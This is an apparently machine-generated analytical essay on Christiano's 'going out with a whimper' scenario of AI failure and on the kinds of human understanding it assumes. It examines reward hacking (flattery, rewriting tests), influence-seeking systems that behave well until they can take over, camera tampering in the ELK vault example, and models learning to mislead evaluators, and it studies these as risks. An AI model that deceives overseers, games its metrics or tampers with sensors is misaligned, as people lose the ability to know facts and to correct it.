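# Three kinds of human understanding in the "going out with a whimper" story of AI failure

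## The 2019 story and three meanings of "understanding"

"Going out with a whimper" is a scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) gradually ends human control over society without any obvious disaster. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, published it on 17 March 2019 as the first part of a post titled *What failure looks like*. The name alludes to the last line of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Hollow Men*. In the scenario, companies, police forces and legislatures hand more and more of their work to systems that excel at improving measured results, such as raising profits or reducing complaints. These measures gradually stop reflecting what people wanted them to represent, attempts to fix the problem fail, and people eventually lose the ability to change their society's direction. Christiano presented this as more realistic than the usual story, in which a powerful and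 malicious machine takes its makers by surprise.

Throughout the whimper story, people fail to understand what is happening. They stop perceiving problems, lose track of how the systems around them work, and cannot tell whether things are going well. They may lack any of three kinds of knowledge. *Knowledge of the world* covers the conditions that the measures are supposed to represent and where those conditions are heading. *Knowledge of the method* covers how an AI system produces its results, both through its actions in the world and through its internal computation. *Knowledge of their own values* covers what they want, or would want after informed reflection that nobody has manipulated. Christiano used everyday words that cover all three, and the plot reads differently depending on which kind the reader assumes.

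### The plot

The story starts from trial and error. An organisation that can quickly measure progress toward its goal can try many strategies and keep the ones that improve the measurement. Or it can build a model that predicts how people will behave, and search the model for the action with the best predicted score. Neither technique requires anyone to know why the chosen strategy works. Both can get a man to vote for a candidate, but they don't work for helping him find out whether he should. Christiano lists several such pairs. Reported crimes are easier to measure than crimes prevented, reported life satisfaction than a good life, and wealth on paper than real control over resources.

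Institutions already tend to favour the measurable half of each pair. Machine learning, in which programs improve from data, widens the gap because a machine can try vastly more strategies than a committee can. In Christiano's account, people's thinking and talking about the future they want is a powerful force at first, but it loses influence as competing forms of reasoning, honed by trial and error, keep improving. This can happen even if people get no worse at reasoning.

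People try to use the new power by giving it proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what they care about. Christiano gives four examples. Corporations deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, and end up mostly manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors in these increasingly profitable companies want to use their money to affect the world, but their advisers only make them believe they have. Law enforcement reduces complaints and raises the reported sense of security, eventually by hiding its failures and coercing citizens. Legislation comes to appear to address real problems because it has damaged the public's ability to see them.

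For a while people notice such failures and fix them with better proxies and ad hoc restrictions. As the whole system grows more complex, fixing them becomes too hard for human reasoning. People then leave the fixing to trial and error too, and that process pursues some measurable objective of its own. Later attempts at large-scale fixes meet the combined resistance of millions of systems that each pursue a simple goal.

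There is no clear warning, though much of the public vaguely senses that something has gone wrong. Its efforts at reform are poorly targeted. Some states slow the adoption of AI and fall behind economically and militarily. Intellectual elites disagree in good faith about whether the situation is bad, because people really are getting richer for a time and the forces at work look much like corporate lobbying or ordinary corruption. By the end, human values are one of many forces shaping the world, and not an especially strong one.

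Part II of the post, "going out with a bang", adds systems that seek influence. Training may produce them because performing well on a training objective is also a good way to gain influence. They behave well as long as that helps them gain influence, and stop once society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. This can turn the slow decline of Part I into a sudden loss of control.

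Christiano gives no data or timetable for any of this, and he remarks that none of the concerns is new. His argument depends most on the claim that proxies "will come apart", and much work outside the post bears on that claim.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, on monetary policy, that any observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Most people now quote the shorter version: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

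*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of intelligent agents, adopts David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. All four could affect a police force that judges itself by its count of reported crimes. In the regressional case, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so the district with the best figures owes part of its success to luck. In the extremal case, strong optimisation moves outside the range where the correlation held. Ordinary patrols lower both crimes and reports, but a force pushing much harder may find ways of lowering reports that no force had tried. In the causal case, the proxy is only a symptom, so a longer report form can discourage callers without preventing any burglaries. In the adversarial case, people with their own aims learn to game the number, as when a commander files burglaries as lost property. The extremal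 mechanism fits the whimper story best, because weak optimisation may show no sign of trouble and the correlation often breaks with little or no warning when pressure rises.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put the same idea into symbols for present-day AI training. Write r\*(x, y) for how good an output y really is in a situation x, and r̃(x, y) for the score that the training process gives it. The "proxy gap" is

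Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

A large gap between a proxy and the real quantity does harm when it makes the worse strategy score better. If victims always reported the same share of crimes, a count of reports would rank police strategies correctly however small the share was. Wang and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" for cases where optimisation systematically shifts a model towards outputs that raise r̃ while r\* falls. They write that high scores go with real quality early in training, but stop doing so when strong optimisation reaches kinds of output that the evaluator had rarely seen. Their examples include padded answers, flattery of the user and, in models that write and run code, rewriting the tests meant to check the work.

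The central step of the whimper story has well-documented small cases, but these are failures of single models. Researchers could document them because they still had some way to tell a good result from a high score. In Christiano's story, the same failure happens to whole institutions once people can no longer tell the two apart.

Not every proxy fails under pressure. Suppose one keeps only the options that score in the top 1% on a measure, then only the top 0.1%, and so on. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect on the true value of the remaining options depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often the measure is wildly wrong. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. *Take Goodhart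 Seriously* (2025) adds the benign case, where extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, so optimising the measure keeps helping.

The weak law applies to Christiano's investors, whose rising profits give them no impact, and the strong law applies to his citizens, whom the police end up coercing. In these terms, his claim that proxies will diverge from what they are meant to measure amounts to predicting that deceit offers more ways to reach an extremely good number than honest work does. That is plausible where a system can frighten or fool the people who supply the number, and much less plausible where nobody can tamper with the count.

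### What the story takes for granted about the machines

Christiano presents both parts of the post as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". He had defined the term a year earlier in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, which says that an AI system is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He repeated this definition almost word for word in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

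The definition concerns motives. An assistant who buys apples because she thinks her employer likes them, when he prefers oranges, is aligned in this sense but mistaken. Better knowledge would make her a better assistant without making her more aligned. Christiano also sets aside the problem of working out which thing is right, and he admits that the definition is imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and a system's motive cannot simply be inferred from its training objective. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but that does not mean humans try to maximise it. He considers the phrase "what the operator wants" even more problematic.

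The story therefore begins with a premise about what AI systems are trying to do and ends with what people can do. Human understanding lies somewhere between the two and is not part of the definition of intent alignment.

### One city, three questions

A city has 1,000 burglaries a year, and victims report 700 of them. The city puts an AI system in charge of its police, and reports fall to 350. Why did reports fall?

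The number of reports equals the number of burglaries multiplied by the share that victims report, and the police figure gives only the product. Burglaries may have fallen to 500 with victims still reporting 70%, stayed at 1,000 with victims reporting 35%, or risen to 1,400 with victims reporting 25%. A resident who cannot tell which of these happened lacks knowledge of the world.

The invented city's problem also arises in real crime data. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports on a survey that asks Americans about the crimes they have suffered, whether or not the police heard of them. Victims reported only 40.7% of burglaries to the police in 2024. Their reasons for not reporting crimes include fear of reprisal and the belief that the police would not or could not help, both of which a police force can influence. The share reported can also change quickly. Between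 2023 and 2024, it rose from 42% to 73% for robbery and fell from 46% to 24% for rape and sexual assault, close to the halving in the invented city. Both changes are statistically significant, though the 2024 figures rest on half the normal sample and are less precise than those of other years. The share for burglary hardly changed.

Answering the question takes a second measure that does not pass through the police, such as a survey of this kind. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) compares the survey with police records. According to the survey, property crimes that victims reported to the police fell by 22% over the decade, from 38.3 to 29.8 per 1,000 households. All property crimes, reported or not, fell by about 12%, from 110.7 to 97.6. On these estimates, roughly half of the fall in reports came from fewer crimes and half from victims reporting a smaller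 share of them. Someone who looked only at reports would have overstated the improvement by a wide margin, even though no AI system or deceit was involved.

The two measures can also diverge. Between 2021 and 2022, the survey's rate of serious violent crime rose from 5.6 to 9.8 per 1,000 people aged 12 or older, while the police-based rate rose only from 3.8 to 4.0 per 1,000 residents. The measures cover somewhat different populations and offences, and surveys also have errors, so a second measure reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it.

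Now suppose a good survey shows that burglaries in the city did fall to 500. The cause may have been better street lighting, or a curfew with patrols that intimidate anyone they find outdoors after dark. The count is true in either case, so a resident who knows it but cannot say what produced it lacks knowledge of the method. So does a resident who sees the patrols but cannot find out why the system chose them over street lamps. A process is *opaque* to a person who cannot follow or check the steps that matter, and both the police operation and the computation behind it may be opaque to residents. The line between method and world is not perfectly sharp, because if the patrols caused the drop, fear in the streets is both part of the method and a condition that residents care about in its own right.

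Even if the residents know about the 500 burglaries, the curfew, and the system's reasons for imposing it, they may not know whether they prefer 500 burglaries with a curfew to 1,000 without one. More facts about burglary will not settle this, because the residents lack knowledge of their own values. An intent-aligned police service, which tries to do what they want, then has no definite goal until someone works out what that is.

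### The story's own words

The table uses the same distinctions to sort the passages about understanding in *What failure looks like*. The right-hand column shows which ones can also be read a second way.

| Passage in Part I | Kind of knowledge it most naturally names | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-measure tasks require people to understand "what we are doing and why it will yield good outcomes" | Method | Values, since someone has to know which outcomes are good |
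| Advisers "manipulate them into thinking they’ve had an impact" (of investors) | World | None |
| Law enforcement creates "a false sense of security" | World | None |
| Legislation succeeds by "undermining our ability to actually perceive problems" | World | None |
| It also succeeds by spreading narratives about "where the world is going and what’s important" | World and values, one in each half of the phrase | None |
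| Repair becomes "too challenging for human reasoning to solve directly" | Method | World, if people cannot make out which proxies have failed |
| There may be no point at which "consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails" | World | Values, if people see the same conditions and judge them differently |
| "The incomprehensible system" optimises for the appearance of prosperity | Method | None |
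| Elites feel "uncertainty about whether the current state of affairs is good or bad" | World | Values |
| Human reasoning cannot compete with "sophisticated, systematized manipulation and deception" | World | Values, if manipulation changes what people want as well as what they believe |

Another reader might sort a row or two differently. Still, the clear cases of lost knowledge of the world are all in the list of proxies that go wrong, where somebody is deceiving somebody else about a fact. The ambiguous passages include the two moments when people might have stepped in, which are the failure of repair and the failure of the elites to raise an alarm. The correct reading matters there because independent statistics would help elites who do not know the facts, but would do little for elites who know them and cannot say whether they like them.

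Christiano never discusses knowledge of one's values separately. He contrasts a society that follows easily measured goals with one that follows "human intentions about the future", and he seems to assume that those intentions exist. The public also keeps some knowledge of the world, in the form of a vague picture of the overall trajectory. Its reforms lack direction, which looks more like ignorance of the method than of the world.

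At the end of Part I, "we ultimately lose any real ability to influence our society’s trajectory". Influence here means the power of people's intentions to change where society is heading, which is not a kind of knowledge. Christiano never separates the three kinds of knowledge or states which of them people must lose before they lose influence. He comes closest in Part II, where he writes that avoiding end-to-end optimisation (training a whole system on its final results alone) might help by "improving human understanding of and hence control over the kind of reasoning that emerges". The word "hence" ties control to knowledge of the method. Part I doesn't make this link. In its example of states that put on the brakes, the leaders understand enough to want to stop, but their states still lose ground because their rivals carry on.

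## Knowing the true state of the world

A resident of the city where burglary reports halved can look out of the window, read the crime figures, or try to work out what the police service will be like in ten years. All three are ways to learn about the conditions behind the measures, but one can fail without the others, and the whimper story treats them differently.

*Visible facts* are those that anyone present can check by looking, such as whether there are bodies in the street or food in the shops. *Aggregate facts* concern quantities that no single person sees, such as a burglary rate. Someone has to define burglary, collect reports or interview a sample, and add up the answers, and a mistake or a lie can enter at each step. *Facts about direction* concern what present conditions are leading to, such as whether a city council that now approves the police budget every year will be able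 to refuse it in a decade. Part of the answer hasn't happened yet, so people can't measure it and have to infer it from an account of how things work.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. For example, viewers can learn visible facts from a video only as long as they have good reason to trust the camera.

The failing proxies in *What failure looks like* mostly hide aggregate facts, such as how much crime there is when people report feeling safe. The legislation it describes also hides where the world is going by spreading convincing stories about it. The post doesn't address whether people would also fail to see what is in front of them, but Christiano discussed that question in the comments.

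### Would the videos still look fine?

Carl Shulman, who also researches risks from advanced AI, complained that *What failure looks like* let readers forget who would end up controlling the armies. Christiano answered in the comments that robot armies were an important part of Part II but not a short-term concern in Part I, where the only problem is specifying goals. He thought developers could probably build systems that really avoid killing people. One simple method is to have a system choose actions that it predicts will lead to videos people rate as acceptable. When the world has gone badly wrong, he wrote, "those videos still look fine". To see that something is deeply wrong, people would have to engage with complicated facts "beyond human comprehension".

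On its author's reading, then, people in the whimper story still see the visible facts accurately. For example, if a citizen sees calm streets on her screen, the streets really are calm.

Shulman replied by quoting an earlier essay in which Christiano had examined a system of this type, which predicts what its sensors will show and looks for actions whose predicted results people score highly. Such a system can earn a high score by making the world good or by controlling what reaches the sensors. The second is often much easier because a picture has to satisfy far fewer constraints than the world does. People could notice the tampering if they followed every action, but they cannot follow complicated plans. For example, the system might cooperate with an outside attacker who corrupts the camera, or copy itself to another server and arrange the attack from there. Shulman asked whether Christiano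 was now very confident that no company would build something with this weakness.

Christiano said that his claim was about the most likely failure and didn't require such confidence. He expected people to solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he found near misses the most realistic failures, with people having at least prevented crude problems like compromised sensors. He also thought tampering should be preventable for a long time, because most plausible routes to a corrupted sensor pass through intermediate stages that leave hints. A weaker AI could recognise the hints, and the offending system would then receive a low reward. He expected this defence to break down eventually, but "quite late".

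The reply depends on what the low reward teaches. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for a general audience, describes a hypothetical case in which developers catch their systems deceiving them, change the training, and then find fewer incidents. The systems may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when they would get caught, and the number of incidents falls in all three cases. Christiano's defence works only if the weaker AI stays good enough at reading hints to keep the tampering from becoming subtle. He offered no evidence that it would, and neither he nor Shulman had data in 2019. Shulman's examples establish that hidden tampering is possible, but a training process might punish the clumsy early versions so reliably that it never reaches the subtle ones.

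"Late" also depends on how time is measured. Christiano thought people could avoid the overt failures "for a long subjective time", which seems to mean time measured by how much happens in it. He expected things to move fast in calendar time, with a robot takeover perhaps on the order of a year after the situation went wrong. He conceded that Part I could be misleading about this, since an onlooker might find the whole period brief. Shulman doubted that this intermediate world would be stable. He argued that people with fairly aligned AI would use it to undo the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly everything.

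### Drift, tampering and persuasion

A corrupted camera is only one of the things that can keep people from knowing the facts. Suppose insurers in the city stop asking burglary victims for a police report, and many victims no longer bother to call. The police still count every call honestly, but the count is now a worse measure of burglary, so the proxy has *drifted* from its target. If a sergeant *tampers* with the measurement by filing burglaries as lost property, the figure is false even as a count of burglary calls. Even when the figures are accurate and relevant, the resident may misinterpret them. They may show burglary rising while a persuasive adviser convinces the resident, wrongly, that victims have merely become more willing to report.

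These failures need different fixes. A better proxy, such as a survey of victims, corrects drift, and inspecting the files can expose tampering. Neither helps much when someone already has the right figures but believes a plausible explanation of why they don't matter.

The whimper story includes drift, tampering and persuasion. Profit drifts away from value to consumers, police forces suppress complaints, and advisers persuade investors that their money has had an effect. The exchange about cameras covered only tampering. Even if Christiano was right that people would catch tampering for a long time, drift and persuasion could still mislead them about aggregate facts and facts about direction.

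### The diamond in the vault

Two years later, Christiano returned to the camera problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so the system operates it. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, estimates how a human would rate each predicted video, and carries out the sequence with the highest estimated rating.

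A person can follow some sequences of actions, but a sequence too complicated to follow might swap the diamond for a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera. The predicted video looks perfect whether or not this happens. But the prediction model must in some sense represent the tampering, since otherwise it couldn't have predicted that the camera would go on showing a diamond after a robber had taken it. The problem in the title is how to get that information out of the model.

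An obvious approach is to train an extra part of the model, the *reporter*, to answer questions. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the developers train the reporter on those and hope it stays truthful in harder ones. But two very different reporters would give correct answers in training. The *direct translator* translates what the model has inferred about the room into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

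Let *z* be the truth about the diamond, as far as the model has worked it out, and let *h* be what a careful person would conclude from the video and the actions. The direct translator answers *z* and the human simulator answers *h*. The training examples come from situations where people get the answer right, so *h* = *z* in every one of them. Both reporters then have exactly the same error, and nothing in the data favours the honest one. If people sometimes mislabel an example, the data favour the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. The two come apart only where *h* and *z* differ, which is where the owner needs help. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sets out what each reporter answers when someone asks whether the diamond is still on its pedestal:

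| Camera shows | Actual state of the vault | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond present | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond | Diamond gone | Yes | No |

A remedy suggested in the table is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. ARC says this could fail because a reporter can produce variety by randomising its behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install more cameras and have them watch each other, but they give two reasons for not relying on this. A sufficiently sophisticated system may defeat any particular set of sensors, so whether the sensors suffice is a matter of luck. They also think it dangerous to live with powerful systems that keep searching for ways to fool their owners while the owners keep adding equipment to protect themselves. This is compatible with Christiano's prediction to Shulman that the defences would last a long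 time, because the vault example is about what to do if they don't. ARC looks for any plausible case in which a training strategy fails, however rare, so the vault example gives no estimate of how often real systems would tamper with cameras.

The question about the diamond is deliberately easy. Everybody knows what it means for a diamond to be in a room, so an owner who hears a truthful "no" knows enough about the world to reject the plan, even if she knows nothing about the method of theft. But this depends on her having a concept that matches something in the model. In one of the document's examples, the model tracks what is at every point in space, so the translator only has to look up which points the diamond occupies and report "inside the vault" or "out of the country". It is much less clear what a translator would look up if a citizen asked whether her society was still steering itself.

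### New York's crime figures

Police statistics are a real case of people tampering with a measure that decides their careers. In 1994 the New York City Police Department introduced CompStat, a management system in which it maps serious crime by computer and holds commanders accountable for the figures at regular meetings. The department has publicised a fall of nearly 80% in serious crime since 1990, and many other forces have copied the system.

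For *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014) surveyed the people who had produced the figures. In March 2012 they emailed an anonymous questionnaire to 4,069 retired New York officers, and 1,962 answered. Excluding those who had retired before 1981 or gave no usable year left 1,770, whom they could group by whether they retired before CompStat or under one of the two mayors who followed. Misuse of CompStat and pressure from managers were the main explanations for manipulated crime reports. An officer's rank, race, sex and education made no difference, which suggests that the cause was the incentive rather than a few bad officers.

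The survey reached only retirees who had chosen to register on a police website, and about half of them didn't reply, so officers with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. But there was other evidence. An officer secretly recorded supervisors telling whole shifts not to take a robbery report unless the victim was willing to come back to the station. Hospitals also kept a count that the police didn't control. Visits to the city's emergency rooms for assault rose 90%, from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline. Visits for assaults with firearms rose from 224 to 514.

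Hospital figures can rise even if assaults don't, for instance because more injured people seek treatment or staff record causes more fully. The rise therefore doesn't prove that assaults nearly doubled, but it makes it hard to accept the police series as accurate.

Most of New York's famous fall in crime was probably real. Fuller, in *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?*, points out that the idea of systematic manipulation is hard to reconcile with the criminologist Franklin Zimring's research on the city's two-decade decline. Eterno and Silverman themselves, in *The Crime Numbers Game*, agree that serious crime fell very substantially and dispute only the extent. New Yorkers who believed the official figures were right that crime was falling but may have been badly wrong about how much. That is a milder loss of knowledge than the one in the whimper story, where the police figures keep improving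 because the police are hiding their failures.

The case also shows how much a check depends on access. When Mark Pomerantz, the head of a city commission against police corruption, asked to see the crime reports, the department refused, the mayor did not overrule it, and Pomerantz resigned. A survey of victims partly avoids this problem because it doesn't need the department's permission. But Eterno and colleagues note that victims who say they called the police rarely know whether the officer recorded the call or how he classified it.

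Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, argues that people who tamper with measurements tend to get caught, as happened with CompStat, because outsiders can make some sense of a human institution. Machine-learning systems are harder to interpret, so their tampering may be harder to catch. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that such systems are far easier to inspect than human brains. He saw no great loss if AI systems replaced individual police officers and the institution around them survived, but he agreed that a single system replacing a whole police force would probably be harder to interpret than the force.

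Clarke accepted the distinction, and the New York case supports it. Most of what outsiders learned there came from insiders who talked, and none of it required reading anyone's brain. An automated force might leave better records than a human one, but it would have no retirees to email and no officers who could tape what happened inside.

### The same gaps around AI systems

Researchers have since found similar gaps in the output of language models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied a standard training method that rewards a model for answers people approve of. People had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks were correct. After the training, the models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The judges' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions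 and by 18.3% on the programs. The researchers could detect this because they had an answer key for the reading questions and automatic tests for the programs. The models are now old and the judges were in a hurry, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Nobody had asked the models to mislead, but the training used approval as a proxy for correctness and increased it in ways unrelated to whether the answers were right.

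Political persuasion can also become more effective while becoming less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about political issues. They measured how far participants' opinions moved and separately checked the accuracy of about 466,000 claims the models made. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Someone who measured only the change in opinion would have judged those techniques successful and missed the loss of accuracy.

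### What surveys and audits can reach

In each of these cases, someone found the gap. Hospitals counted the assaults, an answer key exposed the convincing mistakes, and a separate check of the models' claims showed that the persuasive techniques made them less accurate. This is the best argument against the idea that people must lose knowledge of the world. A society can keep learning aggregate facts if it keeps measures outside the control of whoever wants a good score, even when it doesn't know how the score came about.

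The checks needn't be very frequent either. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* mentions random audits, in which people take extra trouble to establish the right answer and penalise a system heavily for a wrong one they would otherwise have believed. Suppose a successful deception gains a system an amount *g*, an audit catches it with probability *p*, and being caught costs *L*. On average, deception doesn't pay if

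*pL* > (1 − *p*)*g*.

With audits of one answer in a hundred, the penalty must exceed 99 times the gain. If the auditors recognise only half of the deceptions they examine, *p* falls to 0.005 and the penalty must exceed 199 times the gain. A training process can, in principle, impose penalties of that size. If the auditors recognise none of the deceptions, no penalty is large enough. Audits therefore extend the ability to recognise a good result to many more cases, but somebody must already have that ability. Audits also teach a system to be honest only where it expects an audit, which the essay counts as useful provided that audits are common.

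The argument from surveys and audits seems right to me for aggregate facts, but it doesn't seem to extend to facts about direction.

A survey can only sample a population that already exists, so it can't sample the next twenty years. It can measure how often officials overrule the city's police system today. If that rate has fallen from 20% to 5%, the officials may be losing control of the system, or the system may be making fewer mistakes. The survey would be accurate in either case, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

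Better measurement might even make people in the whimper story more complacent. People in that story really do get richer for a while, so an accurate survey of incomes would show good news. Shah, summarising Clarke, adds that all the clear, easily defined metrics will probably be rising, since those are the ones people can turn into targets for AI systems. Forecasting tournaments could help a little, because people can score predictions about next year and learn whom to trust. But they can't score a prediction that control will be gone in twenty years until it is too late to use the result.

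People can still know facts about direction. Climate scientists could warn of warming decades ahead because they understood how carbon dioxide traps heat. Temperature records alone would have shown them a trend but given them no firm reason to expect it to continue. To give a similar warning about an automated police force, citizens would need to know what drives its decisions and how those decisions change the institutions around it.

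## Knowing how AI systems produce their results

A citizen who asks what drives an automated police force may be asking about any of three things. One is its *objective*, what its developers trained it to achieve, such as a low number of reported burglaries. Another is its *operation*, what it does in the world to achieve that, such as imposing a curfew. The third is its *computation*, the internal steps that led it to choose a curfew rather than street lamps.

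Developers can write down a system's objective without knowing that it will choose a curfew, because they let a machine search through strategies to avoid picking one themselves. The objective also doesn't determine what the system is trying to do, as Christiano's comparison with evolution showed. To check the system's motives directly, someone would have to read its computation. Anyone who can't do that has to infer the motives from how the system operates, much as employers judge their staff.

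The first two levels overlap with knowledge of the world. The curfew is also a condition that residents live under, and a resident who knows that the system scores well when there are few reports also knows to distrust the number of reports. Only the computation is completely separate, since someone could know every fact about life in the city without understanding the computation. Most of the abuses in the whimper story, such as coercion and hidden failures, are part of the operation, and a good journalist could expose them without knowing anything about neural networks.

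### Bob and Alice

*What failure looks like* gives the example of a voter, Bob, and a candidate, Alice. Trial and error can persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't advise him on whether he should. A campaign that wants his vote can try each of ten messages on a thousand similar voters, count the pledges, and send Bob the one that won the most, without knowing why it worked. The campaign gets the count within days and can run the experiment again the next week.

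Suppose a friend wants to help Bob decide whether to vote for Alice. Success depends on whether her victory would help create the kind of society Bob wants. That takes years to find out, and nobody will ever see the society her rival would have produced. Anything the friend can measure within days, such as how certain Bob feels, is a poor substitute, because a scare story could raise Bob's certainty as easily as good information could. The friend therefore needs a reason to expect an approach to work, for example that Alice's voting record is a fair guide to what she would do in office. This is why Christiano says such tasks require people to understand "what we are doing and why it will yield good outcomes".

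In his account, people still need data to improve, but they have to understand how to learn from them. If Bob changes his mind after reading Alice's record, he may have learned something, or the friend may have shown him an unrepresentative selection of votes. The friend should trust the approach more in the first case and less in the second, but can't tell them apart just from Bob's change of mind.

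The two jobs are somewhat closer than the example suggests. A helper could practise on questions whose answers are known soon, check whether the people it advised got more of them right, and then apply the same approach to Bob's question. That would turn part of the slow job into a quick one. But it only works if the quick questions resemble Bob's in the ways that matter, and judging whether they do again takes some understanding of why the approach helps.

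Christiano says "we" without specifying who has to do the understanding. An AI adviser might understand politics far better than Bob's friend and really try to help him. It could then give excellent advice even if no human knew how it chose its words, just as a patient can do well under a doctor whose reasoning she can't follow. In that case, the system's understanding would be enough. But if its developers trained it on voters' satisfaction ratings, they may have produced a persuader instead. To tell which they have, they need some idea of why the advice would do Bob good. So humans would still need understanding to judge the adviser, even though they don't need it to produce the advice. The developers could do without it only if they could already count on the adviser's motives, and the whimper story assumes that they can't.

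The developers mostly need to know the operation, which includes which facts the adviser picks, which it leaves out, and why that choice should help. The computation becomes important when two advisers behave alike for different reasons. One might give Bob accurate facts because they bear on his decision, while another might do so to win trust that it can exploit later.

### Trusting what one cannot follow

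Philosophers of science met a version of this problem in computer simulation. Paul Humphreys, in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether she should believe the result. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. For example, a program she hasn't read yet is opaque to her, but a weather simulation with more steps than she could read in a lifetime is essentially opaque.

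Opacity in this sense varies from person to person and over time, so a system may be opaque to a city council but much less so to its builders. It also depends on what counts as relevant, since someone checking a sum needs to know much less about the calculator than someone repairing it.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can be justified in trusting even an essentially opaque simulation. They build on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. The evidence of reliability they describe includes tests of the program against its specification and against measurements, checks that the results hold when the model is changed, the record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

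Arithmetic partly determines how much a good record can show about a system's reliability. If a system fails at a rate *q*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance drops to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean tests are good evidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand cases. The calculation assumes that future cases resemble the tests and that the testers would recognise a failure. Both assumptions are doubtful in the whimper story, where AI systems keep changing the society around them and some succeed by concealing failures.

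Medicine has long relied on opaque processes. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for some seven decades before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, chemicals that promote pain, fever and inflammation. The doctors had good reason to prescribe it, because they could see fevers fall. But studies didn't link aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox, until around 1980. Neither eighty years of successful use nor Vane's discovery had revealed the danger. Researchers found the link by comparing sick children who had taken aspirin with others who hadn't, which Durán and Formanek could fairly count in their favour.

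Alison Hills argues in *Understanding Why* (2016) that a person can know why something is so because an expert told her, without understanding why. For Hills, understanding is a set of abilities that includes following an explanation, giving one in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusions about similar but not identical cases. Vane's 1971 discovery that aspirin blocks prostaglandins gave doctors this kind of understanding. They could explain why aspirin harms the stomach, whose lining prostaglandins help protect, and could expect the same trouble from a new drug that blocks them. They could have predicted little about the new drug from aspirin's record alone.

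Bob is in a similar position. If an adviser with a perfect record tells him to vote for Alice, he may be justified in doing so, but if Alice changes her platform the next morning, he has to ask again. Someone trying to help him *figure out* how to vote would still have more to do. Bob doesn't understand the case for Alice, and he could come to understand it without learning anything about the adviser's computation.

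Aspirin is easier to trust than an AI adviser in one respect, because it can't tamper with the thermometer.

### Machine-written proofs

Mathematics provides the best case for trusting results whose origin nobody understands. Lean is a programming language in which people or machines can write proofs that a computer can check step by step. If the checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, whether a mathematician or an uninterpretable neural network wrote the proof. People only have to trust the checker and make sure the formal statement means what they think it means.

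The resulting proofs can be far too long to read. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem took a swarm of AI agents 11 days and ran to about 13 million lines, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Anyone can inspect a given line, but nobody will inspect all of them, so the whole proof is opaque to every mathematician by Humphreys's definition. Mathematicians still have excellent grounds for believing the theorem.

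OpenAI released a much larger collection of results in October 2026. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems and published abridged summaries of its reasoning for only 10 of the groups. How the model found the rest is almost entirely hidden, and a Lean proof doesn't show it. For a smaller batch, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the results, people wrote them up with its help, and the model translated the arguments into Lean only afterwards.

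The translation can also differ from the original. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, start from the simple true theorem that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factors *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, while *p*(0) is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this proof in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. This confirms the theorem, but the original proof is still wrong.

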